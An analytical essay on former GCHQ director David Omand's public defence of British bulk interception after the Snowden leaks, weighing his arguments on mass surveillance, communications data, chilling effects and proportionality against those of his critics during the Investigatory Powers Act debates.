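# David Omand on bulk surveillance powers, Snowden and the Investigatory Powers Act

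## David Omand, the Snowden disclosures and British surveillance law in 2013

Sir David Omand is a retired British civil servant and a former director of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications for the British government. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and passed to journalists. Some of the documents described how GCHQ collected internet traffic in bulk, and for the next three years politicians, judges and campaigners argued over whether it should. Omand became one of the main public defenders of the practice. In his view, using a computer to sift large volumes of traffic for a few wanted items is not mass surveillance, provided that law, warrants and oversight limit what people may then examine.

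### Omand's career and his part in the law

Omand joined GCHQ in 1969, after an economics degree at Cambridge, and returned to run it in 1996–97. He then became Permanent Secretary, the most senior civil servant, at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He stayed there until 2000, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *David Omand*. From 2002 to 2005 he was the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator, in effect Downing Street's security adviser, and drew up the counter-terrorism strategy known as CONTEST. He gave Van Puyvelde (2020) his own account of these years in *Profiles in Intelligence*. He is now a visiting professor at King's College London. He also sits on the advisory board of Paladin Capital, which invests in cyber security start-ups, according to the college's *Professor Sir David Omand*.

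Omand's Home Office post bears most directly on the dispute, because he was the department's top official when Parliament passed the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), the main British interception law at the time of the disclosures. He was therefore defending a law he had helped to bring in. He declared this interest to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies on Parliament's behalf, and added that he had "put a lot of effort into understanding" the Act (*Privacy and Security Inquiry, Public Evidence Session 8*, 2014). He also told the committee that he had personally scrutinised most of the warrants going to the Home Secretary and had occasionally sent one back because officials had not made the case.

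That experience makes him a good witness on how carefully Whitehall officials read applications to tap a named suspect's telephone in the late 1990s, but a weaker one on the programme that caused the row, which by all accounts began in 2011, six years after he left government.

### What Snowden disclosed about GCHQ

The Guardian reported on that programme, Tempora, on 21 June 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's (2013) summary of the reports a week later, GCHQ had been tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry internet data in and out of Britain, which gave it access to an enormous flow of traffic from North America to and through the country. The agency could store this data for up to 30 days for analysis, according to HuffPost's *GCHQ Secretly Accessed Fibre-Optic Cables For Phone And Internet Spying*. It also shared material with the NSA. Statewatch's *GCHQ taps fibre-optic cables for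 secret access to world's communications* reproduces the Guardian's opening sentence, which referred to "vast streams of sensitive personal information".

GCHQ would not discuss the programme but insisted that it was "scrupulous" in obeying the law. Benjamin Ward of Human Rights Watch replied that, if the reports were true, the government had been snooping on millions of people inside and outside the country. They could both be right, because an agency can follow the letter of a broad enough statute and still collect data from millions of people. Very few people outside government knew how broad this statute was.

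### How RIPA's warrants worked

RIPA provided for two kinds of interception warrant. A section 8(1) warrant targeted a named person or set of premises, and in domestic cases the Home Secretary signed it. These warrants authorised the familiar telephone tap and caused little controversy.

A section 8(4) warrant let GCHQ intercept communications in bulk without naming anyone. It covered "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands. The Foreign Secretary signed a certificate, attached to the warrant, that described the kinds of material people could look at. GCHQ would tap a cable and its computers would search the traffic with selectors, such as email or IP addresses. Analysts could then examine only the results that fitted the certificate's description.

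Omand explained the need for the looser form with a hypothetical case from 2014. Ministers want to know whether paramilitaries in eastern Ukraine are taking direction from Moscow, but nobody in London knows the men's names or which buildings they are using, so an 8(1) warrant is impossible. Officials must instead describe a purpose to the Foreign Secretary and explain why a search would be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if a permitted aim requires it, and proportionate if it intrudes no further than that aim justifies. The Act allowed three aims: national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, and economic well-being where a threat from abroad also affected national security. Omand conceded to the Intelligence and Security Committee that one could call such a warrant looser than the domestic kind. He thought the deciding question was whether ministers and officials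 had genuinely applied the tests of necessity and proportionality to the certificate.

Communications data covered the who, when, where and how of a message, but not its content. A senior officer in the police force or agency concerned could authorise a request for it without a minister's signature. Omand said that the drafters had deliberately kept the definition narrow. For web browsing, it covered only the address up to the first slash, so an investigator could learn that a suspect had visited Google or Amazon, but needed a warrant to see what the suspect had searched for or bought, because that counted as content. He said that a phone's address book and a full browsing history also counted as content and required a warrant, although journalists often include both in the looser term "metadata".

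Bulk interception was the best known of the bulk powers, but the later arguments also covered the bulk acquisition of communications data from telephone and internet companies, bulk personal datasets (databases about many people, most of them of no intelligence interest) and bulk equipment interference (large-scale hacking to obtain intelligence about people overseas).

The main events between the first disclosures and the new law were these:

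- June 2013: the first stories from Snowden's documents appear, with the Tempora report on 21 June.
- 20 July 2013: Guardian staff destroy hard drives holding Snowden's files while GCHQ technicians look on, a scene that opens Carnegie Council's *Secrets and Allies* (2014).
- 18 August 2013: police at Heathrow hold David Miranda, the partner of the Guardian journalist Glenn Greenwald, for nine hours and seize the drives he is carrying.
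- October 2013: Omand gives The Times his verdict on Snowden.
- December 2013: Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, answers questions from MPs.
- October 2014: Omand gives evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which reports in March 2015.
- July 2015: the Independent Surveillance Review, a panel that includes Omand, publishes its report.
- November 2015: the government publishes a draft Investigatory Powers Bill.
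- November 2016: the Bill becomes the Investigatory Powers Act.

### Omand's verdict on Snowden

Omand spoke to The Times in the same week that Andrew Parker, the head of the domestic security service MI5, called the exposure of GCHQ's "reach and limits" a gift to terrorists. Omand's view was more divided. The BBC's *Snowden leaks 'worst ever loss to British intelligence'* quotes him calling the original wish to start a debate "a responsible thing to do". But he called the taking of 58,000 top-secret British documents "the most catastrophic loss to British intelligence ever", much worse than Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, the British officials who passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War and into the 1950s.

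The number comes from Oliver Robbins, the deputy national security adviser, who gave it to the High Court that August in a statement defending the use of the material from Miranda's luggage. Press Gazette's *High Court told Miranda was carrying ‘58,000 highly classified UK intelligence documents’* (2013) quotes him as saying that an external hard drive held approximately 58,000 "highly classified" British documents. Omand's "top-secret" was a little stronger than the evidence, since ITV's *The damage of Edward Snowden's revelations* (2013) reports that a large proportion of the material was either Secret or Top Secret. But the scale supports his distinction between whistleblowing and theft. ITV observed that a couple of PowerPoint presentations had been enough to make the public point about surveillance, whereas the drive held, by Robbins's account, personal information that could identify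 intelligence staff, including some serving overseas. The handling of the material was also a concern, because although most of the data was encrypted, Miranda had been carrying the password to one of the files on a piece of paper.

Omand said that experts were working on "the assumption" that all or almost all of the information in Snowden's documents would by then be in the hands of Moscow and Beijing. The government had adopted the same assumption in August, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. An agency with staff and methods to protect has good reason to plan for the worst, and Omand was careful to call this an assumption. But he also called the Snowden loss much worse than the betrayal by Burgess and Maclean, who are notorious because they gave secrets directly to a hostile power. That comparison treats the assumption as confirmed fact.

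Snowden denied it that same month. He said he had taken no documents to Russia and that there was "a zero percent chance" that the Russians or Chinese had received any, according to DW's *Snowden*. He had an obvious interest in denying it, and he could not vouch for copies he had already given to other people.

### The dispute over the damage

Vince Cable, the Business Secretary, took a view of the disclosures close to Omand's, although he said that the Guardian had performed "a very considerable public service". In his fuller answer to the BBC, he called the whistleblowing positive but found the handing over of a large amount of genuinely important intelligence material "more worrying". He disagreed with Omand about oversight. Cable thought that Britain needed proper political oversight of the intelligence services and that "arguably we haven't until now", whereas Omand has always held that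 the British system met the standards of the European Court of Human Rights.

Rusbridger disputed that the disclosures had done damage. When the BBC put Parker's warning to him, he answered that security officials "will always say that" and pointed to similar warnings from the 1990s. In December he told the Commons home affairs committee that the Guardian had published less than one percent of the files and kept the rest secure, as James and Holden (2013) reported in *British editor tells parliament Snowden data is secure*. He added that senior British and American officials had told him there had been no damage. A month earlier the heads of GCHQ, MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6 had publicly claimed the opposite, as Computer Weekly's *The Guardian denies Snowden stories damaged national security* noted. Outsiders have little means of judging who was right, because Rusbridger's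 officials were unnamed and the agency heads could not show their evidence. Ponsford (2013), in *Lord Falconer ‘sceptical’ about damage done by leaking Snowden documents*, reported that Lord Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor, was also sceptical of the agency heads, and gave a figure of 850,000 people who could already have seen the files.

But Rusbridger could vouch only for his own newspaper, and other people held copies. Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026) traces three copies that the film-maker Laura Poitras gave out in May 2013, one of them to a recipient who has never been publicly named. The research is anonymous and so calls for caution, but if it is right, neither Snowden nor any single editor could guarantee the security of the whole archive. That would not show that a foreign service obtained it.

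Omand also doubted, in the Times interview, that journalists could tell which details would damage security if they printed them. HuffPost's *Snowden Leaks 'Most Catastrophic Loss To British Intelligence Ever'* quotes him as saying that one disclosure plainly exposed "an intelligence technique which should have remained secret". This kind of harm does not depend on Moscow or Beijing, because anyone under surveillance could read the article and change phones.

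In January 2015, Omand debated Ewen MacAskill, one of the Guardian reporters on the story, at University College London. MacAskill said Snowden "did the world a favour" because people now knew how far mass surveillance reached. Omand still argued that the disclosures had done at least as much damage as Burgess, Maclean and their fellow spy Kim Philby. Garland (2015), who was in the audience, writes in *Snowden and Beyond* that both positions were predictable. She left wondering why the public had been "kept in ignorance for so long".

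Later evidence has done little to settle whether the disclosures harmed intelligence. In June 2015 the Sunday Times ran a front-page story on the harm to Western intelligence agencies, including the claim that Russia and China had broken into the files. Hackett (2015), in *This interview encapsulates why everyone is outraged about the controversial Sunday Times' Snowden story*, criticised it for relying heavily on unnamed officials and repeating unsubstantiated claims, so the story added little evidence for the 2013 assumption of harm. The Metropolitan Police opened a criminal investigation into the journalists who had reported on the documents. Gallagher (2019), in *UK Police Snowden Probe Declared "Inactive"*, learned from a freedom of information request that by December 2019 the investigation was "inactive", with no arrests or prosecutions in six years. This outcome is some evidence about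 the legal risk of publishing, but very little about harm to intelligence.

The spread of encryption is the effect that outsiders can most easily observe. Omand told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2014 that companies were, "post-Snowden", making devices that even they could not open, so a warrant could not get at the data. MacAskill had begun to encrypt much of his own correspondence. It is hard to say how much of the change to blame on Snowden, and Omand was "all in favour of encryption" for everyday use, so long as a legal warrant could overcome it.

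If the leak harmed GCHQ's partnership with the NSA, the harm does not seem to have lasted. In November 2025 Omand told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, at its hearing *The UK’s future relationship with the US* (2025), that intelligence sharing with the United States "is as good as it ever was". He said he was retired and spoke only for himself. He was answering a general question about the alliance, so his answer is weak evidence that he had changed his view of Snowden.

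### The out-of-date codes

Omand came to accept that the government was partly to blame for the public's reaction. He told the Intelligence and Security Committee that RIPA was "incomprehensible", though not deliberately so. Ordinary readers therefore depended on the codes of practice, the official guidance that the Home Office was supposed to keep current. The interception code had been due for revision for years. When the Interception Commissioner, Sir Anthony May, finally explained the system in plain English, Omand asked why nobody had done it earlier.

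He went further in November 2015, in evidence to the Science and Technology Committee's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2015) inquiry. He said the Home Office had made a mistake over the previous five years by failing to update the codes so that citizens could know how it was using the existing law. If it had updated them, he said, the Snowden case would not have been the "shock, horror" that it apparently was for many people.

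This is a considerable admission from a former head of that department. It implies that officials could have told the public much more about bulk interception without revealing anything useful to an adversary, but chose not to or never got round to it. A revised code might still not have prepared anyone for the scale of Tempora, because it could have explained that an 8(4) warrant permits bulk collection without disclosing how many cables GCHQ had tapped.

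By Omand's own standard, the public explanation should have come before the surveillance. Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Services Debate* (2013) records that the Liberal Democrat MP Julian Huppert quoted him in the Commons on 31 October 2013, three weeks after the Times interview. Omand had said that new methods of intelligence gathering should "rest on parliamentary and public understanding of what is involved". Huppert used the quotation to argue for new rules, and it supported his case well, because Tempora had been running for two years before the public heard of it. The following April, in Prospect's *Snowden revelations* (2014), Omand called on ministers to justify the agencies' powers afresh for the digital age, a task he said was "now overdue" after Snowden.

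## Does computer filtering of bulk data count as mass surveillance?

Omand wanted ministers to explain bulk interception because he thought the public had misunderstood it. In *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*, he wrote in February 2014 that the debate contained a "category error". He said that Britain certainly had bulk access to the internet, but that journalists were wrong to treat this as mass surveillance, which he said Britain did not conduct.

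Omand defined mass surveillance as the pervasive observation of a whole population, or a large part of it, by human beings who examine what people think and do. GCHQ's computers take in a great deal of traffic, but analysts see only the small part that the certificate allows. Since nobody looks at the rest, he argued, nobody is observing the population. He also disliked the phrase because it brought to mind the Stasi, the East German secret police, and he called its use against GCHQ "journalistic sleight of hand".

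Omand's conclusion follows from his definition if the filters work as he says. His critics mostly attacked the definition. People commonly call a street camera a surveillance camera even when nobody is watching the monitor, and it is not obvious why a machine that scans email should be different.

### One message through the filter

When a student in Leeds emails a cousin in Toronto, the network breaks the email into packets, each carrying the addresses of sender and recipient. The packets may cross the Atlantic by different routes. If GCHQ is tapping one of the cables, its equipment copies the packets that pass through it. Omand told the Intelligence and Security Committee that computers could not analyse all this traffic as it arrived, so GCHQ might have to hold it in a temporary store, or buffer, "possibly for a day or two". The computers then compare the stored traffic with their selectors.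 If nothing matches, the system discards the email and no one reads it. If the cousin's address is a selector, an analyst can see that the two were in touch, and can read the email if a warrant covers its content.

Campaigners have challenged this simplified account. About five years after Snowden's disclosures, Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, pointed out in its *Submission to the IPCO request for comments on bulk warrants* that a system looking for one person's messages has to look into every packet in the flow to sort and reassemble them. GCHQ's computers therefore process the student's email even when they discard it.

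The group also summarised the parliamentary committee's 2015 description of two GCHQ systems. The first looked for identifiers belonging to known suspects. The second covered fewer cable channels and ran complex searches over selected categories of traffic to find people nobody yet suspected, then gave analysts a list of results. Omand's description fits the first system well. In the second, the student's email could reach an analyst because it resembled something of interest, although neither cousin was a suspect. The certificate would still limit what the analyst could look at, but the computer would do more than check addresses against a list.

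### The bank's fraud algorithm

Omand compared computer filtering to his bank's fraud checks. He told the committee that he paid for almost everything by card and that his bank ran every transaction through a fraud algorithm, so a computer was examining the most intimate details of his spending. Now and then the bank sent him an automated message asking whether he had been in Sweden buying herring. If he answered no, a member of staff began to investigate and might stop the card. He had "no objection whatever" to the algorithm, because he knew that a person would see his data only if there was evidence of fraud.

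The comparison holds on his main point, because most people do let a machine scan records that they would hate a stranger to read. It also shows that a filter can protect privacy, since the alternative would be clerks going through everyone's statements.

The comparison with a bank is weaker on consent. The customer opened the account and accepted its terms, and he can switch banks or pay in cash if he dislikes the bank's methods. The student in Leeds agreed to nothing and cannot choose which cable carries her email. The bank is also largely protecting the customer's own money, whereas GCHQ is looking for threats to other people and may be checking her.

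The two cases differ most in what happens after a match. Omand's bank asks him about the herring before it does anything else, and he can correct the mistake in a minute. A GCHQ analyst would look at the student's communications in secret, without first asking whether she had meant to contact a suspect, and she would probably never learn of it or have a chance to explain. False matches therefore matter more in intelligence than in banking, and the comparison, which Omand himself called "a rough analogy", doesn't show how common they are.

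Ross Anderson, professor of security engineering at Cambridge, argued the opposite. He asked the Science and Technology Committee to imagine the state running automated programs over every bank account in the country. It might start by looking for missing VAT, which most voters would accept, and within five years move on to duplicated expense claims. This would feel oppressive even if nobody read an innocent person's bank statement.

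When the MP Julian Lewis put it to him that merely collecting the data infringed privacy, Omand came close to agreeing. He replied that if an authoritarian government with no legal safeguards held the material, "yes, we would be right to worry", but that Britain had law, regulation and oversight. This answer is reasonable, but it rests on different grounds from his definition of mass surveillance. An authoritarian government could use the same filters and show its analysts just as little, at least at first. If its citizens would be right to worry, then collection and filtering are dangerous before anyone looks at the data, and British citizens are relying on the safeguards to control that danger.

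### Surveillance without a human reader

Mark Ryan, professor of computer security at Birmingham, made the objection most directly, at a December 2015 hearing of the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill. The Bill allowed the state to collect and automatically process data about people whom nobody suspected of a crime. "It is the processing of data about everybody," he said, "and in my opinion that is mass surveillance." Ryan counted the processing itself as mass surveillance, whether or not an analyst ever saw the result.

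Omand replied, "But it is not processing data about everybody." He was disputing the facts, and he had a point, since GCHQ tapped only some cables. But his reply didn't address Ryan's principle. If processing the data of people who aren't under suspicion counts as surveillance, a system that does this to millions of them is mass surveillance, even if it misses everyone else.

Paul Bernal, a law lecturer at the University of East Anglia, told the same hearing that the EU's Court of Justice had consistently treated gathering and holding data as engaging privacy rights. Omand strongly disagreed with how Bernal applied the judgments. He thought the court had not considered collection followed by selection. Bernal also worried about theft. Hackers had recently broken into the telecoms company TalkTalk, and he thought a store of everyone's browsing records would attract more hackers. A thief can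 use such a database to harm people even if no official has ever opened it, and Omand's definition of surveillance does not cover that risk.

A month earlier, Joss Wright, a research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, had discussed what machines could do in more detail at the Science and Technology Committee. He disagreed that surveillance begins only when a person reads something, a view he called "a fundamental philosophical point". He said analysts of large datasets could already have computers find patterns in the activity of individuals and groups "before a human ever gets involved in the loop", and he could imagine cases where no human was ever involved. If one computer can work out who belongs to a group and another can act on that conclusion, a test that requires a human observer would not count the process as surveillance.

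Mike Jackson, a retired Birmingham academic on the same panel, was more sympathetic to Omand about current practice. He accepted that GCHQ examined only a very small percentage of what it collected, but said this was partly because it could not yet process all of it. He warned that once the data existed, better methods might open it up to mass surveillance "in new ways".

Omand made a similar point about cameras in his written evidence. He predicted that as software became able to recognise faces and patterns in CCTV footage, using CCTV would more often count as "directed surveillance", which requires authorisation under British law. He was discussing a different part of RIPA and did not apply the point to cables. But he accepted that better software can change how the law treats a recording system even when the cameras stay the same.

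Open Rights Group argued that "mass surveillance" was the right name for the whole process, from wholesale interception to the analysis of populations. Its most troubling example was Optic Nerve, a GCHQ programme described in the leaked documents. The group said it affected 1.8 million Yahoo users in six months, without targeting any of them individually, and collected millions of images from their webcam conversations, many sexually explicit. GCHQ apparently used the images to improve facial recognition software. The group warned that its information was partial and probably contained mistakes. If its account is broadly right, GCHQ kept intimate pictures of people whom no selector had picked out, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that discards almost everything.

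### The evidence that surveillance deters readers

Wright also argued that surveillance has chilling effects, meaning that it deters people from legal activities. He told the MPs that in a survey of 1,200 people about the Snowden revelations, 78% felt they would need to be more careful about what they said and searched for online. He also said that views of a set of sensitive Wikipedia articles fell by 20% in June 2013, from just under 3 million the month before. He did not name the studies, but both figures match work by Jonathon Penney, who later published the results while at the University of Toronto.

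Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014. He asked them to imagine several situations, including the government monitoring online activity. In response to that one, 78% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they would be more careful about what they said online, and the same share said so about their searches. Wright gave the correct figure but misdescribed the question, because respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical case, not reporting how they had reacted to Snowden. It is also easy to agree that one would be "more careful". When Penney changed the watcher to an internet company, 61% still said they would be more careful about what they said, so a good part of the response may be to monitoring of any kind.

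The Wikipedia study is better evidence because it measured behaviour. In an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2016, Penney took 48 English-language articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He compared their monthly views before and after June 2013, over a period of 32 months. The size of the fall depends a good deal on how one measures it:

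| What Penney measured | Fall |
|---|---|
| Average monthly views of the 48 articles, before and after June 2013 | about 19% |
| Immediate drop in June 2013, estimated from the trend | over 30% |
| The same, leaving out the article on Hamas | just under 25% |
| Immediate drop for the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns | about 26% |
| Immediate drop for 23 articles on domestic security agencies and related subjects | about 19%, not statistically significant |
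| Immediate drop for all of English Wikipedia | about 15% |

Wright's 20% appears to be the first of these, which Penney gives as 19.5%. It compares averages over more than a year on either side, so it does not measure the sudden drop between May and June, for which the estimates are larger. Penney left the Hamas article out of the later tests because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership in two of the months.

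But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, and probably few people were avoiding unrelated articles for fear of the NSA. Subtracting that general fall leaves a drop of around ten percentage points that might be due to the disclosures. The security articles are a useful comparison because they cover related subjects that readers had less reason to think suspicious. After a further statistical correction, their drop shrank to 7%, while the drop for the terrorism articles stayed at 25%.

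Penney also found that readership of the terrorism articles kept falling after June, which he took as evidence of a lasting effect. That conclusion is less secure, because he counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to their phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, noted this limitation. The move to phones could by itself produce a slow decline, though it would not easily explain a sharp fall in one month, and the security articles showed no comparable decline.

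So there probably was a chilling effect in June 2013, though it was smaller than Wright's figure suggests and it is unclear how long it lasted. It matters to the argument about filtering because a reader who is afraid to open the article on dirty bombs has no idea whether a computer or an analyst would notice the visit, and is deterred either way. Omand thought the fear was unjustified, and told the Intelligence and Security Committee that ministers should "dispel the illusion" of mass surveillance. Yet he had also recommended to the committee a speech by Lord Neuberger, the President of the Supreme Court, on how people lose freedom of expression when they hold back for fear that others will find out. By that reasoning, even a mistaken fear does harm. A clearer explanation of the filters might have reduced the fear, but Penney did not test in his studies whether such an explanation would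 reassure anyone.

### Communications data and the first slash

Omand's defence also relied on the distinction between communications data and content. Communications data included a web address only up to the first slash. Omand regarded this limit as a major protection, because most investigations could proceed without anyone reading a message. Critics replied that communications data, which had less protection than content, could be just as revealing.

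Ross Anderson and Omand gave the Science and Technology Committee opposite readings of the draft Bill, and neither persuaded the other. Anderson's example was an online calendar. He argued that the Bill would class it as communications data because it records who met whom and when. An investigator for the financial regulator could then, he said, find out which banker had lunched with which solicitor. Omand said this was wrong, because communications data would show only that the person's device had contacted Google's server, and the calendar entries would be content that required a warrant. Anderson answered that the Bill also covered data that machines extract from content. If he emailed someone to suggest meeting at the pub at nine, and the email service turned this into a reminder, the appointment would become communications data.

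Wright gave an example in which the law clearly separates content from communications data. When someone watches a film on Netflix, the content is the film, which millions of other people have seen. The time they chose to watch it is communications data, and reveals more about them. Omand agreed that communications data was sensitive, "but not as sensitive" in most cases. He thought a workable system had to accept some exceptions, because the authorities made about half a million requests for such data a year, and ministers and judges could not examine every one.

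"The definitions are clear; it is reality that is fuzzy," Omand told the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill in December. He compared the problem to the difference between dangerous and careless driving. Some cases fall on the wrong side of the line, he said, but hard cases are not a basis for making law.

This is a fair reply to the calendar example, which is a borderline case, and probably to the Netflix one. It is a weaker reply to Bernal, who objected to the ordinary use of communications data in bulk. Computers can sort and combine this data far more easily than they can interpret what people write, partly because English words such as "quite" can be so ambiguous. An analyst with the right software could infer someone's sexuality from a fairly small number of website visits. People can also choose their words, but they have little control over the data their devices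 generate. Bernal concluded that the two kinds of data are "differently intrusive", with content sometimes mattering more for an individual and communications data mattering more across a population. That difference matters most when data is collected in bulk.

Omand did not dispute how much the data could reveal. When Anderson said that police officers called it "gold dust", Omand agreed entirely and said this was why they were so keen to have the Bill. But data that valuable to investigators can hardly be of only modest concern to the people it describes. The volume of requests explains why a minister cannot sign each one, but it does not show that the intrusion is slight.

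The dispute grew sharper over internet connection records, which the government presented as the only new power in the Bill. Internet companies would have to record which services each customer's devices connected to and keep those records for up to 12 months. James Blessing, who chaired the Internet Services Providers' Association, told MPs that its members held no such records and would have to inspect packets to create them. Ross Anderson thought the government had understated the power, because an investigator could ask for every website that two suspects had both visited in a month, and then for everyone else who had visited the same sites. He had worked with similar searches against advertising fraud while on sabbatical at Google, and thought they needed the same safeguards as interception. Omand replied that an ordinary police officer could not simply make such a request, because it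 would have to go through a specialist contact point and get independent approval.

Asked what more technology could offer the authorities, Omand told the Science and Technology Committee that he "would have gone slightly further" than connection records. He said a full web log, showing the pages a person had visited and not just the sites, would be "rather more useful". He accepted that this was not "saleable at the moment" and said he would not push the case. The remark is awkward because he had praised the first-slash rule as a safeguard, and a full log would require companies to keep what comes after the slash. He may have meant that companies should store this data but investigators should still need a warrant to read it. That would fit his general view that controls should apply when data is examined, but it would also mean recording what the whole country read online in case some of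 it proved useful.

### What Omand accepted in 2016

Omand put his position more carefully the following year in *Global Security Challenges and Data* (2016), a short paper for a policy forum at Columbia University. He asked governments and campaigners to accept that bulk access engages people's privacy rights, whether their information is moving through a cable or sitting in a database. In his view, how far bulk access intrudes then depends on whether the algorithms that filter and select material for analysts are lawful, necessary and proportionate. He still treated mass surveillance as a separate practice that should be unlawful.

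This was an advance on his answer to Julian Lewis in 2014, when he told critics of collection that British safeguards meant they did not need to worry. If a right is "engaged", the state must justify interfering with it, so the state now needed a justification from the time GCHQ sought access to the cable, not just from the time an analyst opened a file. It also brought Omand closer to Ryan and Bernal than the 2015 exchanges suggest. They still disagreed about whether to call this mass surveillance and whether the interference could be justified, but Omand's position no longer depended on the claim that a person's privacy is unaffected until somebody looks at the data.

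His new test also separates two kinds of filter that his original 2014 definition does not count as observation. A program that checks the student's address against a list of suspects and then deletes it intrudes very little, while one that builds a profile of her from her browsing intrudes a good deal more, even if no analyst ever reads the profile. If the intrusion depends on the algorithm, somebody has to examine the algorithm, and Omand had already told MPs in November 2015 that the judges overseeing the new law would need technical experts to help them do it.

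In the same paper he proposed that the law should treat the most revealing metadata, "such as the complete browsing history of an individual", like content. Police would keep ordinary access to records of who called whom, when, where and for how long. This largely answered Bernal's point about aggregation, since Omand recognised that many small facts can together be as private as a letter. He did not say whether a year's list of websites, with each address cut off at the first slash, would count as a complete history. If it would, the internet connection records he had defended a few months earlier should have required a warrant.

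## Are bulk powers necessary and proportionate?

By 2016 Omand accepted that the state must justify bulk interception from the moment it seeks access to a cable. Privacy International's *Submission IPB Joint Committee* divided necessity into efficacy and legality and argued that the government had demonstrated neither for the bulk powers, whereas Omand thought the government could demonstrate both.

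### Why a warrant for a named person was not enough

Omand's first argument was technical. An old telephone tap was attached to one line, but a suspect's packets may travel over several cables alongside other people's, so GCHQ has to tap everyone's traffic to collect them.

The civil liberties organisation Liberty (2016) accepted most of this. It called tapping a cable an invasion of privacy but agreed that GCHQ had to do it to filter the traffic, and that foreign companies could not always supply an overseas target's messages. It objected to what GCHQ stored afterwards. The packet argument therefore justifies the tap, but it doesn't show that GCHQ needs to keep anything beyond the messages of people it already suspects.

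Omand's example of the unnamed paramilitaries in eastern Ukraine goes further, because GCHQ has no suspect to start from. Analysts might look for phones in use in the area, see which are in touch with Russian officials, and only then have somebody to name. A targeted warrant would require them to name a suspect before the search that is meant to find one.

Omand said he had no idea whether GCHQ had done this in Ukraine. But it did something similar in Afghanistan, according to *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* by David Anderson (2016), a barrister who was then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. GCHQ identified mobile devices around Camp Bastion, the main British base, and picked out those in contact with known insurgents. Reading the messages revealed a plan for a co-ordinated attack. GCHQ already knew some of the insurgents in that case, so it had a place to start.

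Omand's third argument, which he made to the Intelligence and Security Committee, was that detectives were turning to the intelligence agencies for records they had once obtained fairly easily from telephone companies. Internet companies, he said, often had no business reason to keep such records and were mostly based abroad. Parliament had authorised the agencies to help with serious crime in 1989 and 1994. The argument explains why the police want GCHQ's help, but it supports bulk interception less strongly, because Parliament could instead require companies to keep more records. Omand also mentioned encryption, but that makes intercepted messages harder to read too.

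### Omand's six principles

Omand did not think that usefulness alone could justify secret intelligence. He attached six principles to his written evidence, citing his 2010 book *Securing the State*. The principles closely follow just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). Omand adapted the Latin terms to intelligence, separating questions about having a capability at all from questions about using it in a particular case.

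Sufficient cause means that the possible harm to the country must be serious enough to justify tapping cables. Omand thought British law ensured this by limiting the purposes of collection, although he told the committee that national security was "notoriously difficult to pin down". Integrity of motive rules out hidden agendas, so analysts must really be looking for what the Foreign Secretary approved. Proportionate methods intrude no more than necessary, which for a cable means discarding as much traffic as possible, as early as possible. Right and lawful authority requires approval at the proper level and a chain of people who can be held to account.

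The two remaining principles are harder to apply to bulk interception. One requires a reasonable prospect of success, which officials can judge easily enough when they know whose telephone they want to tap. They will find it much harder to judge for a cable, because nearly everything on it will be worthless to them and they cannot say beforehand what the rest will contain. Omand also included the likely effect of an operation being exposed under this principle. The public reaction in 2013 suggests that officials had given too little thought to exposure.

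The principle of last resort permits secret methods only when there is no reasonable way to get the information without them. A government can try diplomacy before it goes to war, but GCHQ has to collect messages continuously, because they will be gone if it waits for other methods to fail. In practice, then, the principle can restrain only searches of what GCHQ has collected. It concerns the choice between secret and open methods, so whether GCHQ should prefer a targeted tap to a bulk one is a question of proportionality.

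Omand also thought it "a huge mistake" to talk of trading privacy for security. He said security was also a right, and that countries without enough of it could not protect any other rights. But his written evidence relied on a poll that asked people about just such a trade. In that poll, from January 2014, 71% of British adults wanted the government to prioritise reducing the threat from terrorists and serious criminals "even if this erodes" the right to privacy. He concluded that the public approved of the current balance.

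### How long GCHQ should keep the data

Omand was stricter about storage. He wrote that GCHQ should keep intercepted material only for the minimum time its approved purposes required, and that it would be a mistake to copy the American practice of holding large quantities of material for very long periods before selecting or analysing it. When the committee asked whether companies might hold the data instead, he said this could be a useful safeguard but would not cover every service that criminals and terrorists used.

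British practice was more restrained than American, but less so than his "day or two" of buffering might suggest. A leaked GCHQ document that Liberty reproduced gives Tempora's storage times as three days for content and 30 days for metadata. Under a separate power, the agencies acquired communications data in bulk from telephone companies and could keep it for 12 months. The limit for the comparable American programme was five years.

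"Minimum necessary" is also an elastic standard. In 2015 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a key value of bulk collection was its record of the past, which lets analysts trace contacts a suspect made before they knew of him. By that reasoning, an extra month of storage nearly always has some value. Omand's limit would require the agencies to give up some useful data, and he did not say how to decide how much.

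### Had bulk interception found new suspects?

In October 2014, Julian Lewis asked Omand whether the agencies could publish old cases in which bulk interception had saved lives. Omand began by citing the Home Secretary's statement that 95% of criminal cases used communications data. Lewis interrupted to say that in many of those cases the police already suspected the person concerned, and asked whether searching bulk data had produced new leads.

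Omand replied that MI5, MI6 and the police depended on the products of bulk interception. GCHQ took the largest share of the intelligence budget, and if the other agencies thought this was a waste, they would be the first to say "we could use this money rather better than they could".

This is better evidence than it may first appear, because the other agencies have a motive to complain and can see the secret results. But GCHQ does much besides bulk interception, so satisfaction with GCHQ does not show which of its methods are worth the money. Its customers also have no reason to consider the privacy of people they never hear about. Omand had not answered the question about new suspects. He worried that publishing one case would lead to questions about the next, though he agreed it was worth considering whether the agencies could say more.

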